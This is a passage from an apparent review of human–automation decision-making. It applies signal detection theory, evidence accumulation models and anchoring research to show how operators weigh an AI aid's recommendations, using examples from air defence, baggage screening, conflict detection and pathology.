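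c after "hostile" = c₀ − k × ln(h/f)/d′

c after "friendly" = c₀ + k × ln[(1 − f)/(1 − h)]/d′

The number k is the share of the ideal adjustment that the operator makes. An operator with k = 0 ignores the advice, one with k = 1 gives it the weight it deserves, and one with k = 0.5 makes half the ideal adjustment. Robinson and Sorkin's model does not contain k in this form. It is used here for illustration, as is the assumption that the operator's habitual lean carries over unchanged into both cutoffs. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) represents an operator's trust in the system with an equivalent ratio, the actual distance between the two cutoffs divided by the ideal distance.

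The two adjustments are equal in size only if the system's errors are balanced. In an example by Meyer and Kuchar, the operator and the system each have a d′ of 1, the system raises alerts readily, and a miss counts as twice as bad as a false alarm. The operator's best criterion is −0.69 without the system, −1.32 after an alert, and +0.31 when there is no alert. An alert therefore moves the criterion by 0.63, while the absence of one moves it by about 1.0, because a system that alerts so readily rarely misses a threat. The weighting of misses against false alarms affects only the starting point, as would the base rate of threats.

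The formulas assume that the evidence has the same spread for both kinds of object. They also assume that threats and harmless objects are equally common and that both errors are equally serious; otherwise, zero is not the best value of c₀. Finally, the system's errors must be independent of the operator's, so that the hostile aircraft the system misses are no harder for the operator than the others.

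Finally, the label must not change how well the operator reads the data. *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal* describes an experiment in which people judged the average tilt of 30 striped patches and received a cue before or after seeing them. A simple model that moved only the criterion reproduced the cues' effects, which supports this assumption. But Meyer and Kuchar mention another experiment in which people's sensitivity seemed to depend on whether an alert was present, perhaps because they examined the evidence more carefully after one.

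### Operator A receives advice

Operator A from the earlier examples has a d′ of 1.37 and a criterion of −0.16. A now works with the system that has h = 0.90 and f = 0.10, and makes half of the ideal adjustment. Since ln(9) = 2.20, the ideal adjustment is 2.20/1.37 = 1.61, and half of it is 0.80. A's criterion becomes −0.96 after "hostile" and +0.65 after "friendly". A treats a 9 to 1 recommendation as if it were 3 to 1, the square root of 9. That would be the correct response to a system that was right 75% of the time instead of 90%.

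| Object | Recommendation | A alone calls it hostile | A with advice calls it hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | "Hostile" (right) | 80% | 95% |
| Hostile | "Friendly" (wrong) | 80% | 51% |
| Harmless | "Friendly" (right) | 30% | 9% |
| Harmless | "Hostile" (wrong) | 30% | 61% |

We calculate A's overall rates by weighting each row by how often it occurs. The online supplement *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* does the same for an operator who adjusts perfectly. A's overall hit rate is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.51, or about 0.91, and the overall false-alarm rate is 0.10 × 0.61 + 0.90 × 0.09, or about 0.14. The unrounded values give a d′ of 2.38 and a c of −0.13.

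A's criterion now differs by 1.61 between contacts labelled "hostile" and those labelled "friendly". The pooled criterion is still almost the same as A's old one of −0.16, because the system gives both labels equally often and the shifts cancel out. Anyone who compared only the pooled and old criteria would miss the advice's effect on A's lean.

With the system's recommendations, A has a d′ of 2.38, far better than A's unaided 1.37 but below the system's own 2.56. In a set of 200 objects, half of them hostile, A alone makes 50 errors, the system alone makes 20, and the two together make about 24. A catches nine of the system's 20 mistakes but also overrules about 13 correct recommendations, so A would make fewer errors by accepting every recommendation.

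A neutral operator with the same sensitivity (d′ = 1.37) and k = 1 reaches a d′ of 2.66, or about 18 errors. This is the best anyone with that sensitivity can do with these labels, and it requires following wrong advice often. When the system wrongly calls a harmless object hostile, the ideal operator also calls it hostile 82% of the time. In a two-stage experiment, the ideal operator would accept 96% of the correct recommendations that contradicted a wrong first answer, but also 76% of the wrong recommendations that contradicted a correct first answer.

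A formula that Berger and colleagues use for the accuracy of an advised person shows why this is still the best policy:

accuracy = p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × HR

Here p_H and p_AI are the accuracies of the operator and the AI working alone, and HR and FAR are the rates at which the operator accepts right and wrong advice after disagreeing with it. For the ideal operator, the three terms are 67.7% (both are right), 1.8% (the operator rightly refuses the advice) and 21.3% (the operator rightly accepts it), which add up to 90.8%. Refusing more wrong advice could add at most 5.7 points to the middle term. But an operator with a d′ of 1.37 could do that only by also refusing more right advice, which would reduce the last term by more than the middle term gained. So a high rate of following wrong advice does not prove that an operator uses a system badly.

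### How much a second judge can add

Even with ideal use, operator and system together are only 0.8 percentage points more accurate than this system alone. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible result for many pairs and found that the partners gain most from each other when they are about equally good. An operator and a system that each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the system has only 0.5, the operator's 1 rises to about 1.08, and if it has 2, the pair reaches about 2.06, so the operator adds almost nothing. A rough formula for the maximum is

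best d′ ≈ √(d′_operator² + d′_system² − 0.3 × d′_operator × d′_system)

For Operator A's sensitivity and the 90% system, the formula gives 2.72, slightly more than the exact 2.66. Without the last term under the root, it would give 2.90, the result when the system shows how strong its evidence is and the operator weights that evidence perfectly. A bare label gives a lower result because "hostile" looks the same whether the system has overwhelming evidence or barely enough.

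Misjudging the system can reduce performance by more than ideal use would improve it. Suppose an operator with A's sensitivity and no lean works with a system that is right only 60% of the time. Ideal use would raise d′ from 1.37 to 1.43. If the operator instead treats the system as if it were right 90% of the time, d′ falls to 0.85 and accuracy drops from 75% to 66%. Ignoring the system would leave d′ at 1.37, only 0.06 below ideal use. When the system is much better, the danger is trusting it too little. Meyer and Kuchar conclude that designers should take most care to prevent misplaced trust where the operator and the system differ most in ability.

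### Seven rules for combining two judgments

Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments with 113 people to find out how people combine their own judgment with a system's. Each participant classified random-dot images as mostly blue or mostly orange. Each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour, so the difference was small. A cover story presented the images as samples of a fictional mineral. Participants classified 100 images alone and 100 with help from a system that was right 93% of the time, and half the participants did the aided block first. The system's answer appeared for one second before the image. The instructions gave the system's accuracy, and participants learned after every image whether they had been right.

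Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven rules for combining two judgments. The next table applies each rule to a neutral operator with A's sensitivity and the 90% system. The last column shows each rule's predicted d′ minus the d′ participants achieved, across the three experiments combined.

| Rule | How it produces the final answer | d′ in the example | Predicted minus observed d′ |
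|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Average both strengths of evidence, giving the better judge more weight | 2.90 | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Average both strengths of evidence equally | 2.78 | +0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Shift the cutoff by the ideal amount | 2.66 | +0.69 |
| Either one | Say "threat" if the operator or the system does | 2.43 | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Always use the answer of the better judge | 2.56 | +0.29 |
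| Probability matching | Take the system's answer as often as the system is right | 2.40 | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settle each disagreement at random | 1.88 | −0.27 |

The system raised participants' sensitivity (d′) by 0.54 on average. But they did worse than five of the seven rules predicted, and their results lay between the predictions of the two least efficient rules, closest to probability matching. Participants classified 84 or 85% of the images correctly alone and about 90% with the system, which would have classified 93% correctly by itself.

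In the first and third experiments, participants also saw a number showing how strong the system's evidence was, which could have let them perform better than any yes-or-no label allows. They did not perform measurably better than participants in the second experiment, who saw only the label. Awarding five points for each right answer and deducting five for each wrong one made no clear difference either. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, then tried presenting the system's judgment as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions, but people remained highly inefficient with every format. The difficulty of combining two opinions probably doesn't fully explain this, because McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that pairs of people used each other's judgments much more efficiently.

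Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley repeated the comparison with a more realistic task in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022). Participants looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images of baggage, again with a system that was right 93% of the time. Over three experiments, the researchers varied when the advice appeared, how certain participants could be about the target and how common knives were. The results were similar each time and worse than with the dots. They came closest to the coin-flip rule, the least efficient of the rules compared. For the operator in the table, that rule gives a d′ of 1.88 and an accuracy of 83%, while accepting every recommendation would give 90%.

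The change from the dot task to the bag task altered many things at once, so it is hard to say why people did worse. Participants had to search each image, and someone who has searched a bag and found no knife may see little reason to believe a system that reports one. The use of d′ could also contribute to the difference, because d′ assumes that the signal and noise distributions have equal spreads, and Sterchi and colleagues found unequal spreads among airport screeners.

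### Too small a shift, or none at all on some objects

None of the fixed rules in the table matched both the participants' sensitivity and their criteria after each recommendation, so Bartlett and McCarley also fitted a contingent criterion model with adjustable cutoffs. The fitted criteria averaged −0.54 after one label and +0.60 after the other, while the ideal criteria were −1.19 and +1.19. The distance between the fitted criteria was 48% of the ideal distance, which gives a k of 0.48. Participants treated a system that was right 93% of the time roughly as if it were right 78% of the time, even though they knew the true figure.

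People generally adjust their criterion less than they should when threats become more common or errors more serious. Researchers call this pattern "sluggish beta", after another measure of the criterion, and too small a shift in response to a recommendation would fit it. Meyer and Kuchar describe an early experiment in which people listened for a sound while a light indicated whether it was likely to have occurred. The light shifted their criterion too little, except when it was very reliable. People then listened less closely, even though they could still have detected the sound better by ear than by relying on the light.

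However, an operator can produce two different criteria without ever moving a cutoff. Some operators may simply take the system's label for certain objects and ignore it for the rest, always judging by their usual cutoff when they judge at all. When an experimenter sorts the answers by recommendation, this strategy also looks like a liberal criterion after "hostile" and a conservative one after "friendly". The following figures are for Operator A and the 90% system:

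| A's strategy | c after "hostile" | c after "friendly" | Pooled d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts the cutoff by half the ideal amount | −0.96 | +0.65 | 2.38 |
| Takes the system's label for 50% of objects | −0.83 | +0.64 | 1.88 |
| Takes the system's label for 88% of objects | −1.68 | +1.55 | 2.37 |

Judged by the criteria alone, the half-size shift looks the same as deferring on half of the objects, and judged by the pooled d′ alone, it looks the same as deferring on 88%. With enough trials, the two measures together could show whether a single operator is shifting the cutoff or deferring. This is harder to establish for a group, because its members may defer at very different rates. Bartlett and McCarley fitted a deference model of this kind to their data, and it did as well as the contingent criterion model. The deference model scored 2374 and the contingent criterion model 2375 on a measure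 that rewards fit and penalises complexity, where lower is better and a difference of 3 to 7 counts as considerable evidence.

Bartlett and McCarley still preferred the shifting-cutoff model. The deference model fit the data only if participants' rates of deferring were spread evenly from never to always, and Bartlett and McCarley thought it unlikely that people vary so widely. Their argument is reasonable but not strong, because Layher and colleagues found nearly as extreme differences in how far people shift their cutoff.

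In air defence, shifting the cutoff and deferring to the system lead to different mistakes. Suppose the system labels an airliner "hostile" when the data leave hardly any doubt that it is harmless. An operator who shifts the cutoff will overrule the system, since the evidence is far below even the lowered cutoff. An operator who defers on half of all objects has a 50% chance of calling the airliner hostile. If the contact is doubtful, with evidence of 0.40, Operator A will always agree with the system, because A's cutoff after "hostile" is −0.28 on the same scale. The operator who defers will still agree only half the time. Bartlett and McCarley therefore suggested comparing clear and doubtful objects in future experiments.

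Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, tested the too-small shift by varying the difficulty of the task. In two experiments, participants judged from numerical readings whether a signal was present, and the typical readings for signal and noise were further apart for some groups than for others. Varying difficulty is useful because the ideal shift in c is ln(h/f) divided by d′, so halving an operator's sensitivity doubles the ideal shift, while a fixed habit of deferring would not change in this way. The researchers fitted one model with shifting cutoffs, one with deference on some trials, and one in which people choose randomly between these two strategies on every trial.

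The mixture fitted best, so the too-small shift is only part of the explanation. Operators also tend to hand some decisions over entirely. A mixture can imitate both of the simpler models, which gives it an advantage in fitting almost any data, and people probably don't choose between strategies at random. For example, they may defer when they are tired or short of time. Still, a k of 0.48 is best understood as a summary of behaviour across decisions, since an operator with that value may never have placed a cutoff half way on any single object.

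### Why good systems go to waste

The formula for the ideal shift also predicts that people should lose most by adjusting too little when the system is most accurate. For someone with Operator A's sensitivity, the ideal shift is 0.30 with a system that is right 60% of the time, 1.27 with one that is right 85% of the time and 2.33 with one that is right 96% of the time. A person who hardly responds to advice is therefore close to ideal with the worst system, whose advice is nearly useless, and far from it with the best. Bartlett found this pattern in an experiment with systems of these three accuracies. The two better systems improved people's sensitivity more than the worst did, but people came closest to the best possible result with the worst one.

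*Leaving money on the table* (2026) varied the accuracy of the system and the difficulty of the task among 127 participants. Participants fell furthest short of the ideal when the system was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the two conditions in which the formula requires the largest shift. Difficulty has a similar effect when no system is involved. In *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, people with and without autism had to allow for how common each answer was, and both groups' criteria were further from the ideal when the images had less contrast. An operator with poor data thus has the most to gain from a recommendation but tends to miss more of that benefit.

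### When both make the same mistakes

In these calculations the operator and the system err independently. Bartlett and McCarley ensured this in their experiments by having the software draw the system's evidence separately from the image. The cover story explained the separation by having the system test the mineral's chemistry while the participant looked at its colour. A system that reads the same radar data or X-ray image as the operator may make the same errors. For example, an airliner that is off its route and slow to answer an identification request may look hostile to both.

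The neutral operator in the earlier examples is right 75% of the time, and the system is right 90% of the time. The next table compares the case where their errors are independent with the extreme case where the operator also misjudges every object the system gets wrong.

| | Independent errors | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 67.5% | 75% |
| Only the system right | 22.5% | 15% |
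| Only the operator right | 7.5% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 2.5% | 10% |
| Operator and system agree | 70% | 85% |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 96% | 88% |

With complete overlap, the operator and the system agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. An operator who treats a matching recommendation as independent confirmation will be too confident, and on one object in ten both will be wrong with nothing on the screen to indicate it. Whenever they disagree, the system is right, so every time the operator overrules it, the operator adds an error. The sensible policy is to accept every recommendation, which gives 90% accuracy, the most the pair can achieve.

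Partial overlap is more likely in practice. If both could report their full strength of evidence, and r is the correlation between the two among objects of the same kind, the best possible sensitivity of the pair is

best d′ = √[(d′_operator² + d′_system² − 2r × d′_operator × d′_system) / (1 − r²)]

For this operator and system, the result is 2.90 when r is 0, 2.64 when r is 0.3, and 2.56 when r is 0.53. The system achieves 2.56 alone, so a moderate correlation is enough to remove the operator's entire contribution, even with perfect weighting. The same applies to whichever partner is weaker, so an excellent operator would have equally little reason to consult a mediocre system that uses the same data.

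*Systems with Human Monitors* treated the operator and the system as two noisy, partly correlated sources and found that their joint performance depended heavily on how the operator's strategy combined with the cutoff at which the system raised an alarm. The cutoff that gives the best results for the system alone may therefore not give the best results for the pair.

Overlapping errors also make k look too high unless the experimenter first subtracts the gap between the two criteria when operators work unaided. The experimenter can use the unaided answers to measure how often the system and the operators are wrong about the same objects, and must know this to calculate how well they could have done together.

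## What happens while the operator is deciding

Signal detection theory treats a decision as a single comparison between the evidence and a cutoff. It can describe an operator whose cutoff depends on the recommendation (the contingent criterion), but it leaves out the time a decision takes. Operators need seconds to read a contact's speed, altitude and origin, and a recommendation could start them closer to one answer, affect how they read the data, or change how long they keep looking. Evidence accumulation models separate these possibilities by fitting choices and response times together. *Evidence Accumulation Models* (Evans and Wagenmakers, 2020) describes them as having been the dominant models of speeded decisions for several decades.

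### From the starting point to a boundary

In the diffusion model, one of the most successful of these, the operator keeps a running total of the evidence. Each piece of information moves the total up, towards "hostile", or down, towards "friendly". Because the information is noisy, the total moves unevenly and sometimes in the wrong direction. The operator answers "hostile" if the total reaches an upper boundary, *a*, and "friendly" if it reaches a lower boundary, 0. Advice could affect any of four quantities in this process.

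The starting point, z, is where the total stands before the object's data affect it. A starting point halfway between the boundaries favours neither answer. A "hostile" recommendation could move it up, so that the operator needs less evidence to say "hostile" and more to say "friendly". Moving the starting point is the closest equivalent to moving the cutoff.

The drift rate, v, is the average speed and direction in which the evidence moves the total. Drift is fast when the data are clear and near zero when they are ambiguous. A recommendation could add a constant amount to the drift, as if it were one more reading on the display. It could also bring the drift closer to zero by making the operator pay less attention to the data.

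Boundary separation, a, is the distance between the two boundaries and represents caution. A cautious operator gathers more evidence, which takes longer but prevents errors. Operators might widen the boundaries if they distrust the system and narrow them if they feel well supported. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2023) considers it plausible that people narrow the boundaries when they expect an AI to help them, and so answer faster but less accurately.

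Non-decision time is the time an operator needs to take in the display and press the button. Reading an extra label could lengthen this time, which would delay every answer without changing them.

### The same errors at different speeds

If the random part of the total has a standard deviation of 1 after one second (unit noise), the probability that the operator answers "hostile" is

P(hostile) = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

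For a friendly object with a drift of v = −1, a boundary at a = 2 and a starting point halfway, at z = 1, the operator's error rate is 12%. If the system wrongly recommends "hostile" and this moves the starting point to 1.4, the error rate rises to 28.8%. If the recommendation instead weakens the drift to −0.45 and leaves the starting point unchanged, the error rate rises to 28.9%. No experiment of realistic size could distinguish these two effects by counting errors.

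Adding hostile objects doesn't help distinguish a shift in starting point from a shift in drift. With v = 1 and no recommendation, the operator calls 88% of them hostile. Moving the starting point to 1.4 raises this to 95.7%, and so does adding 0.55 to the drift, the same increase that changed −1 to −0.45. In both cases, the calculated criterion moves from 0 to about −0.58.

The times are different, however. The average decision time over all answers is (a × P(hostile) − z)/v, and it can be split by the answer given. For the friendly object, in seconds and without non-decision time, the averages are:

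| | Wrong "hostile" answers | Time, all answers | Time, "hostile" | Time, "friendly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 11.9% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Start moved to 1.4 | 28.8% | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Drift weakened to −0.45 | 28.9% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

When the starting point is closer to the "hostile" boundary, a short run of misleading evidence is enough to reach it, so errors are quick. Correct answers are slow because the total has further to go to reach the other boundary. When the drift is weaker, the total takes longer to reach either boundary, so errors and correct answers are equally slow.

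A head start also makes the error rate depend on speed. Its effect is strongest in quick decisions and fades as evidence comes in, so the error rate falls back towards 12% among the slowest answers. With a weaker drift, the error rate is 29% among fast and slow answers alike. Non-decision time adds the same amount to every response time, so it doesn't change these patterns. Because a recommendation may have several of these effects at once, researchers fit the model to the whole distribution of response times instead of comparing averages.

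### A race between two answers

The diffusion model has only one running total, so anything that moves it towards "hostile" also moves it away from "friendly". The linear ballistic accumulator, which Brown and Heathcote (2008) proposed in *The simplest complete model of choice response time*, avoids this restriction by giving each answer its own total. Each total starts at a random low level and rises in a straight line, at a rate that varies from one decision to the next. The first total to reach its threshold determines the answer.

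Advice can then make the total for the recommended answer rise faster (excitation) or the total for the contradicted answer rise more slowly (inhibition). Suppose an air traffic controller must say whether two aircraft will come too close ("conflict") or not ("non-conflict"), and gives the answer whose total rises by 2 units first. The aircraft are in fact safe. The "non-conflict" total rises by 1.5 units per second and takes 1.33 seconds, while the "conflict" total rises by 1.1 units per second and would take 1.82, so the controller answers "non-conflict".

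If the system wrongly recommends "conflict" and inhibits "non-conflict" by 0.3, the correct answer still wins, but only after 1.67 seconds. If the system instead excites "conflict" by 0.3, the correct answer wins after 1.33 seconds, as before. Either effect can make the wrong answer win when the two rates are closer together to begin with, but only inhibition slows the answers that are still correct.

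### Advice that holds back the other answer

*Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021) used this model to study how people take advice in a simulated conflict-detection task. Participants saw two aircraft at the same altitude, on paths that crossed at right angles, and had eight seconds to judge whether the aircraft would pass within five nautical miles of each other. Conflicting pairs would come within 1.5 miles, and safe pairs would stay at least 8.5 miles apart. A recommendation appeared beneath each aircraft's data in half of the blocks, and a meaningless row of symbols appeared there in the other half.

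Each of the 24 participants made 2,400 decisions over two days, half with advice and half without. The system was wrong on one randomly chosen trial in every ten, making it 90% accurate, about the same as the participants on their own. The experimenters paired each failure with a trial without advice that had matching speeds and distances and the same position in the block. The table compares the averages.

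| | Accuracy with advice | Accuracy on matched trials without advice | Time of correct answers with advice | Time of correct answers without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 94% | 89% | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Advice wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

Correct advice improved accuracy without speeding up responses, and people who rejected wrong advice took almost half a second longer to respond. Inhibition produces this pattern. The participants who were helped most by correct advice were also hurt most by wrong advice (a correlation of 0.79), so the benefit and the harm probably have the same source.

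The fitted model supported this reading. The estimates of inhibition were 10 to 13 times as large as their uncertainty, compared with two to three times for excitation. In simulations from the model, inhibition produced most of the gain from right advice and most of the errors and delay after wrong advice. The thresholds hardly differed between blocks with and without advice. The recommendations therefore changed individual decisions but hardly changed the participants' general caution or their lean toward either answer. However, the system recommended each answer equally often, so participants had little reason to develop a lean.

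Strickland and colleagues also tested whether participants read the advice first and gave the recommended answer a head start, which in this model is equivalent to lowering its threshold. They found no support for this, but a head start may still occur in other tasks. *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) describes a medical-image experiment in which a cue that was right 65% of the time shifted people's bias towards the diagnosis it suggested. That cue served as prior information, so the results may differ because of when the advice appears.

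Inhibition still requires the operator to look at the evidence, because slowing one answer doesn't advance the other. Suppose the controller in the example reads the recommendation but ignores the aircraft, so neither total receives anything from the display. Inhibiting "non-conflict" leaves "conflict" at zero, and neither answer reaches its threshold. With excitation of 0.3 units per second, "conflict" would reach its threshold after 6.7 seconds from the recommendation alone. Strickland and colleagues suggest that people may favour inhibition because it lets them benefit from advice without handing over the decision. Wrong advice can still change the result, as the 73% shows, but only if the aircraft data also provide some evidence for the wrong answer.

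The payment rules also encouraged participants to keep looking. Wrongly accepting a recommendation cost nine times as much as wrongly rejecting one, so a participant who accepted everything would have earned nothing. Participants knew that wrongly accepting cost much more, but not how much more. With advice, their average accuracy was about 92%, slightly better than the system or the participants alone. Under the actual penalties, however, a participant performing at these averages would earn about 3.10 of the 5 Australian dollars available per block, while one who ignored the system would earn about 3.50. Participants relied on the system too much for their own pay, even though relying on it more would have improved their accuracy.

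### When an adviser becomes a trigger

If people hold back from excitation because they don't want to depend on the system, a more reliable system should change their behaviour. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automated decision aids*, using the same kind of task with systems that were right 75% or 95% of the time. They examined whether the system's recommendations affected how participants weighed the evidence or could start a response by themselves.

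The 75% system had smaller effects on choices and response times, and participants trusted it less. They used it mainly as an adviser. In the model fitted for the 95% system, evidence accumulated directly from the recommendation, an effect called excitation. Participants with more excitation also reported more trust. This is a correlation, so trust may have led people to use the advice more directly, or using it successfully may have led them to trust it.

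Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) summarise the two experiments as a general pattern in a later tutorial, *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*. People mostly rely on inhibition when the system is no better than they are, and begin to use excitation when it is better. This is sensible, because relying directly on a superior system causes few errors and can save time. The pattern also means that an operator who reads the data carefully with one system may not do so after an upgrade.

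The wording of the choice may also affect how quickly operators decide. In *Effects of Decision Type and Aid Accuracy on User Performance* (Mahoney and Houpt, 2019), 44 students judged whether bars were short or long. In some conditions they chose the label themselves after seeing a recommendation, and in others they pressed "agree" or "disagree". With a 95% accurate system, some students pressed "agree" very quickly whatever the recommendation, while others took about as long to agree or disagree as they did to choose a label. With an 80% accurate system, agreeing or disagreeing took longer than choosing (a median of 811 against 657 milliseconds on easy trials).

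In the fitted model, drift was faster and caution was lower when students agreed or disagreed with the better system. But Mahoney and Houpt fitted one set of parameters to all the students, so the lower caution may be an average of students who hardly looked at the bars and students who were as careful as usual. An operator who has to select "hostile" or "friendly" can't press "agree", but can still copy the system's label.

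The evidence for inhibition is also less uniform than the first experiment suggests. The 2026 tutorial includes a reanalysis of another conflict-detection experiment, in which participants sometimes also had to watch for particular call signs. With this extra task, the data were 547 times as likely if there was inhibition as if there was none (a Bayes factor of 547). Without it, the condition closest to the 2021 experiment, the Bayes factor was 1.001, so the data favoured neither possibility. However, another test on the same estimate gave a probability of more than 99% that inhibition was above zero. Removing both inhibition and excitation made the model fit much worse, so the advice clearly affected the accumulation rates, but it is less certain how much of that effect was inhibition.

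### Hesitating over an algorithm

People sometimes refuse advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person, and the same models can help explain why. They might consider the algorithm less informative, which would reduce the drift towards its recommendation. They might be against it from the start, which would move the starting point. Or they might want more evidence before deciding.

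van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, compared these explanations in two experiments. Participants looked at X-rays for bone fractures, and each image came with advice that supposedly came from either an algorithm or a person. They took longer over the algorithm's advice. The fitted model attributed this to higher thresholds, meaning greater caution, and found no difference in accumulation rates or prior preference. The result was the same whether the human advisers were supposedly laypeople or expert radiologists.

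Greater caution does not by itself make people reject good advice. Suppose an operator accumulates evidence for accepting or refusing a recommendation, and the data favor acceptance with a drift rate of v = 1. If the decision boundaries are a = 2 apart and the operator starts halfway between them, the operator accepts 88% of the time, after an average of 0.76 seconds. A more cautious operator, with boundaries a = 3 apart, accepts 95% of the time but takes an average of 1.36 seconds. The caution that van Maanen and colleagues found would therefore explain slow decisions better than refusals, unless time runs out or the operator raises the threshold for accepting more than the one for refusing.

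Caution may also be specific to this kind of decision. In *A race to belief* (2025), people chose between an AI and a human as a source of information in 30 situations. The average drift was towards the AI for factual questions (−1.26) and towards the human for social ones (0.70), while the starting point was nearly neutral for both. The type of question therefore affected how people accumulated evidence. But choosing whom to ask is a different decision from judging an X-ray with a recommendation beside it, so the two results don't contradict each other.

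### Many trials, simple tasks and few professionals

Fitting these models takes a lot of data because different combinations of parameters can produce nearly the same behaviour. An operator with v = 1, a = 2 and a non-decision time of 0.30 seconds is right 88% of the time and takes 1.06 seconds on average. An operator with v = 1.25, a = 1.6 and a non-decision time of 0.57 seconds has the same accuracy and average time. The first is more cautious (higher a) and the second reads the data more efficiently (higher v), but only the spread of their response times distinguishes them, with a standard deviation of 0.58 seconds for the first and 0.37 seconds for the second. Estimating that spread well requires many decisions.

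Even 2,400 decisions include few of the most informative ones. Each participant in the 2021 experiment saw only 120 wrong recommendations and, at the average accuracy of 73%, answered about 32 of them incorrectly. Boag and colleagues recommend simulating data with known parameters to check that the fitting method recovers them, and comparing different models of the same decision. Ten objects per operator are too few for this kind of analysis, but they are enough to look for the pattern that inhibition produces, which is more errors after wrong advice and slower correct answers.

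To collect so many decisions, experimenters use short tasks that people can repeat hundreds of times. The models usually assume one continuous build-up of evidence. Boag and colleagues found that the models fitted well in realistic tasks that took 2 to 10 seconds on average, and cite simulations in which the models gave sensible results at up to 7.4 seconds even when the assumption was false. The air-defence task of Kaza and colleagues takes 9 to 15 seconds and requires participants to check several values in a fixed order. This is closer to a series of small decisions, and advice could affect only some of them. The conflict-detection task did not require participants to search for the relevant object. When operators do have to search, a system that directs their attention to the right place could make them faster, even if its label makes them slower to disagree.

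The participants in the 2021 experiment were psychology students and members of the public, with an average age of 22. They had 40 practice trials and learned of each error immediately, while working controllers and radar operators have years of practice and often get no feedback. Experience can change how strongly people respond to outside information. In a medical-image experiment that Boag and colleagues describe, both novices and experts became biased towards the more common diagnosis, but the experts less so. Professionals may therefore also respond less to a recommendation, particularly if they are better at the task than the system.

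## Anchoring and the moment at which the recommendation appears

A display can show a recommendation before the operator has read an object's data, or only after the operator has given an initial answer. If the timing changes the final label, part of the recommendation's influence comes from when it appears and not from the information in it. The usual explanation is anchoring, in which a value or answer seen early pulls later judgments toward it.

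### Anchoring and ordinary learning

Tversky and Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. In their best-known experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw the number 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. A difference of 55 points between two irrelevant numbers therefore shifted the median estimate by 20 points, a ratio of 0.36. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that the weight of advice resembles the indices psychologists use to measure anchoring.

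The wheel of fortune in the classic anchoring experiment gave people random numbers, but an AI system usually provides useful information. An operator should move towards the label of a system that is right 90% of the time, so this movement alone is not evidence of anchoring. To demonstrate anchoring, an experimenter has to show that people move further than the advice justifies, that they move towards uninformative advice, or that the same advice has a different effect when it appears earlier or later.

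How much movement the advice justifies depends on who is more accurate. If the operator and the system both estimate a number, their errors are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, then

best weight of advice = (operator's error)² / [(operator's error)² + (system's error)²]

where "error" means the standard deviation of each one's errors. When the two are equally accurate, the operator should move half way. The best weight is 0.80 if the system's errors are half as large as the operator's, and 0.20 if they are twice as large. A measured weight of 0.50 can therefore be too low, about right or far too high.

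*Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* (Du, Liu and Xian, 2026) came close to testing advice with no information in it. In the study, 214 university teachers read the same student paper with a report from a fictitious AI detector, which put the share of AI-generated text at either 7% or 87%. Teachers who saw the higher figure thought it more likely that an AI had written the paper, and gave it lower marks for originality, language and logical structure. They didn't know that the figure was invented, so their suspicion was reasonable. But they could judge the logical structure from the text alone, so the lower mark for structure looks more like anchoring. Some teachers may also have deliberately marked down work that they thought the student hadn't done. The study used only one student paper and two extreme figures, so ordinary scores may have much weaker effects.

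Another approach is to show people advice that they should be able to recognise as wrong. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to make a prediction with an AI's help. The AI was right 85% of the time during training. In the test, the researchers reversed eight of its correct predictions, all in cases of medium difficulty. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people with less time were less able to move away from the AI's answer. This fits the theory that people start from an anchor and need time to adjust. However, a person who has studied a case for only 10 seconds also knows less about it, and so should rely more on a system that seems to be 85% accurate.

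### A weight of 0.51 among pathologists

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task on the same images with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI's predictions were very accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for the rest.

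On average, the final estimates were about halfway between the experts' first estimates and the AI's predictions (mean weight 0.51). A statistical model gave similar coefficients, 0.55 for the expert's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's prediction. Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect. But they also cite research in which a weight of about 0.50 is considered sensible when the adviser is independent and well-intentioned, and in which people usually move only about 30% of the way toward the advice. By that standard, the experts used the advice well. The AI also reduced their average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Some experts were consistently more accurate than the AI and others less, so the best weight differed between experts.

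The 0.51 may also overstate how much the AI influenced the experts. Rosbach and colleagues calculated it with a variant of the usual formula:

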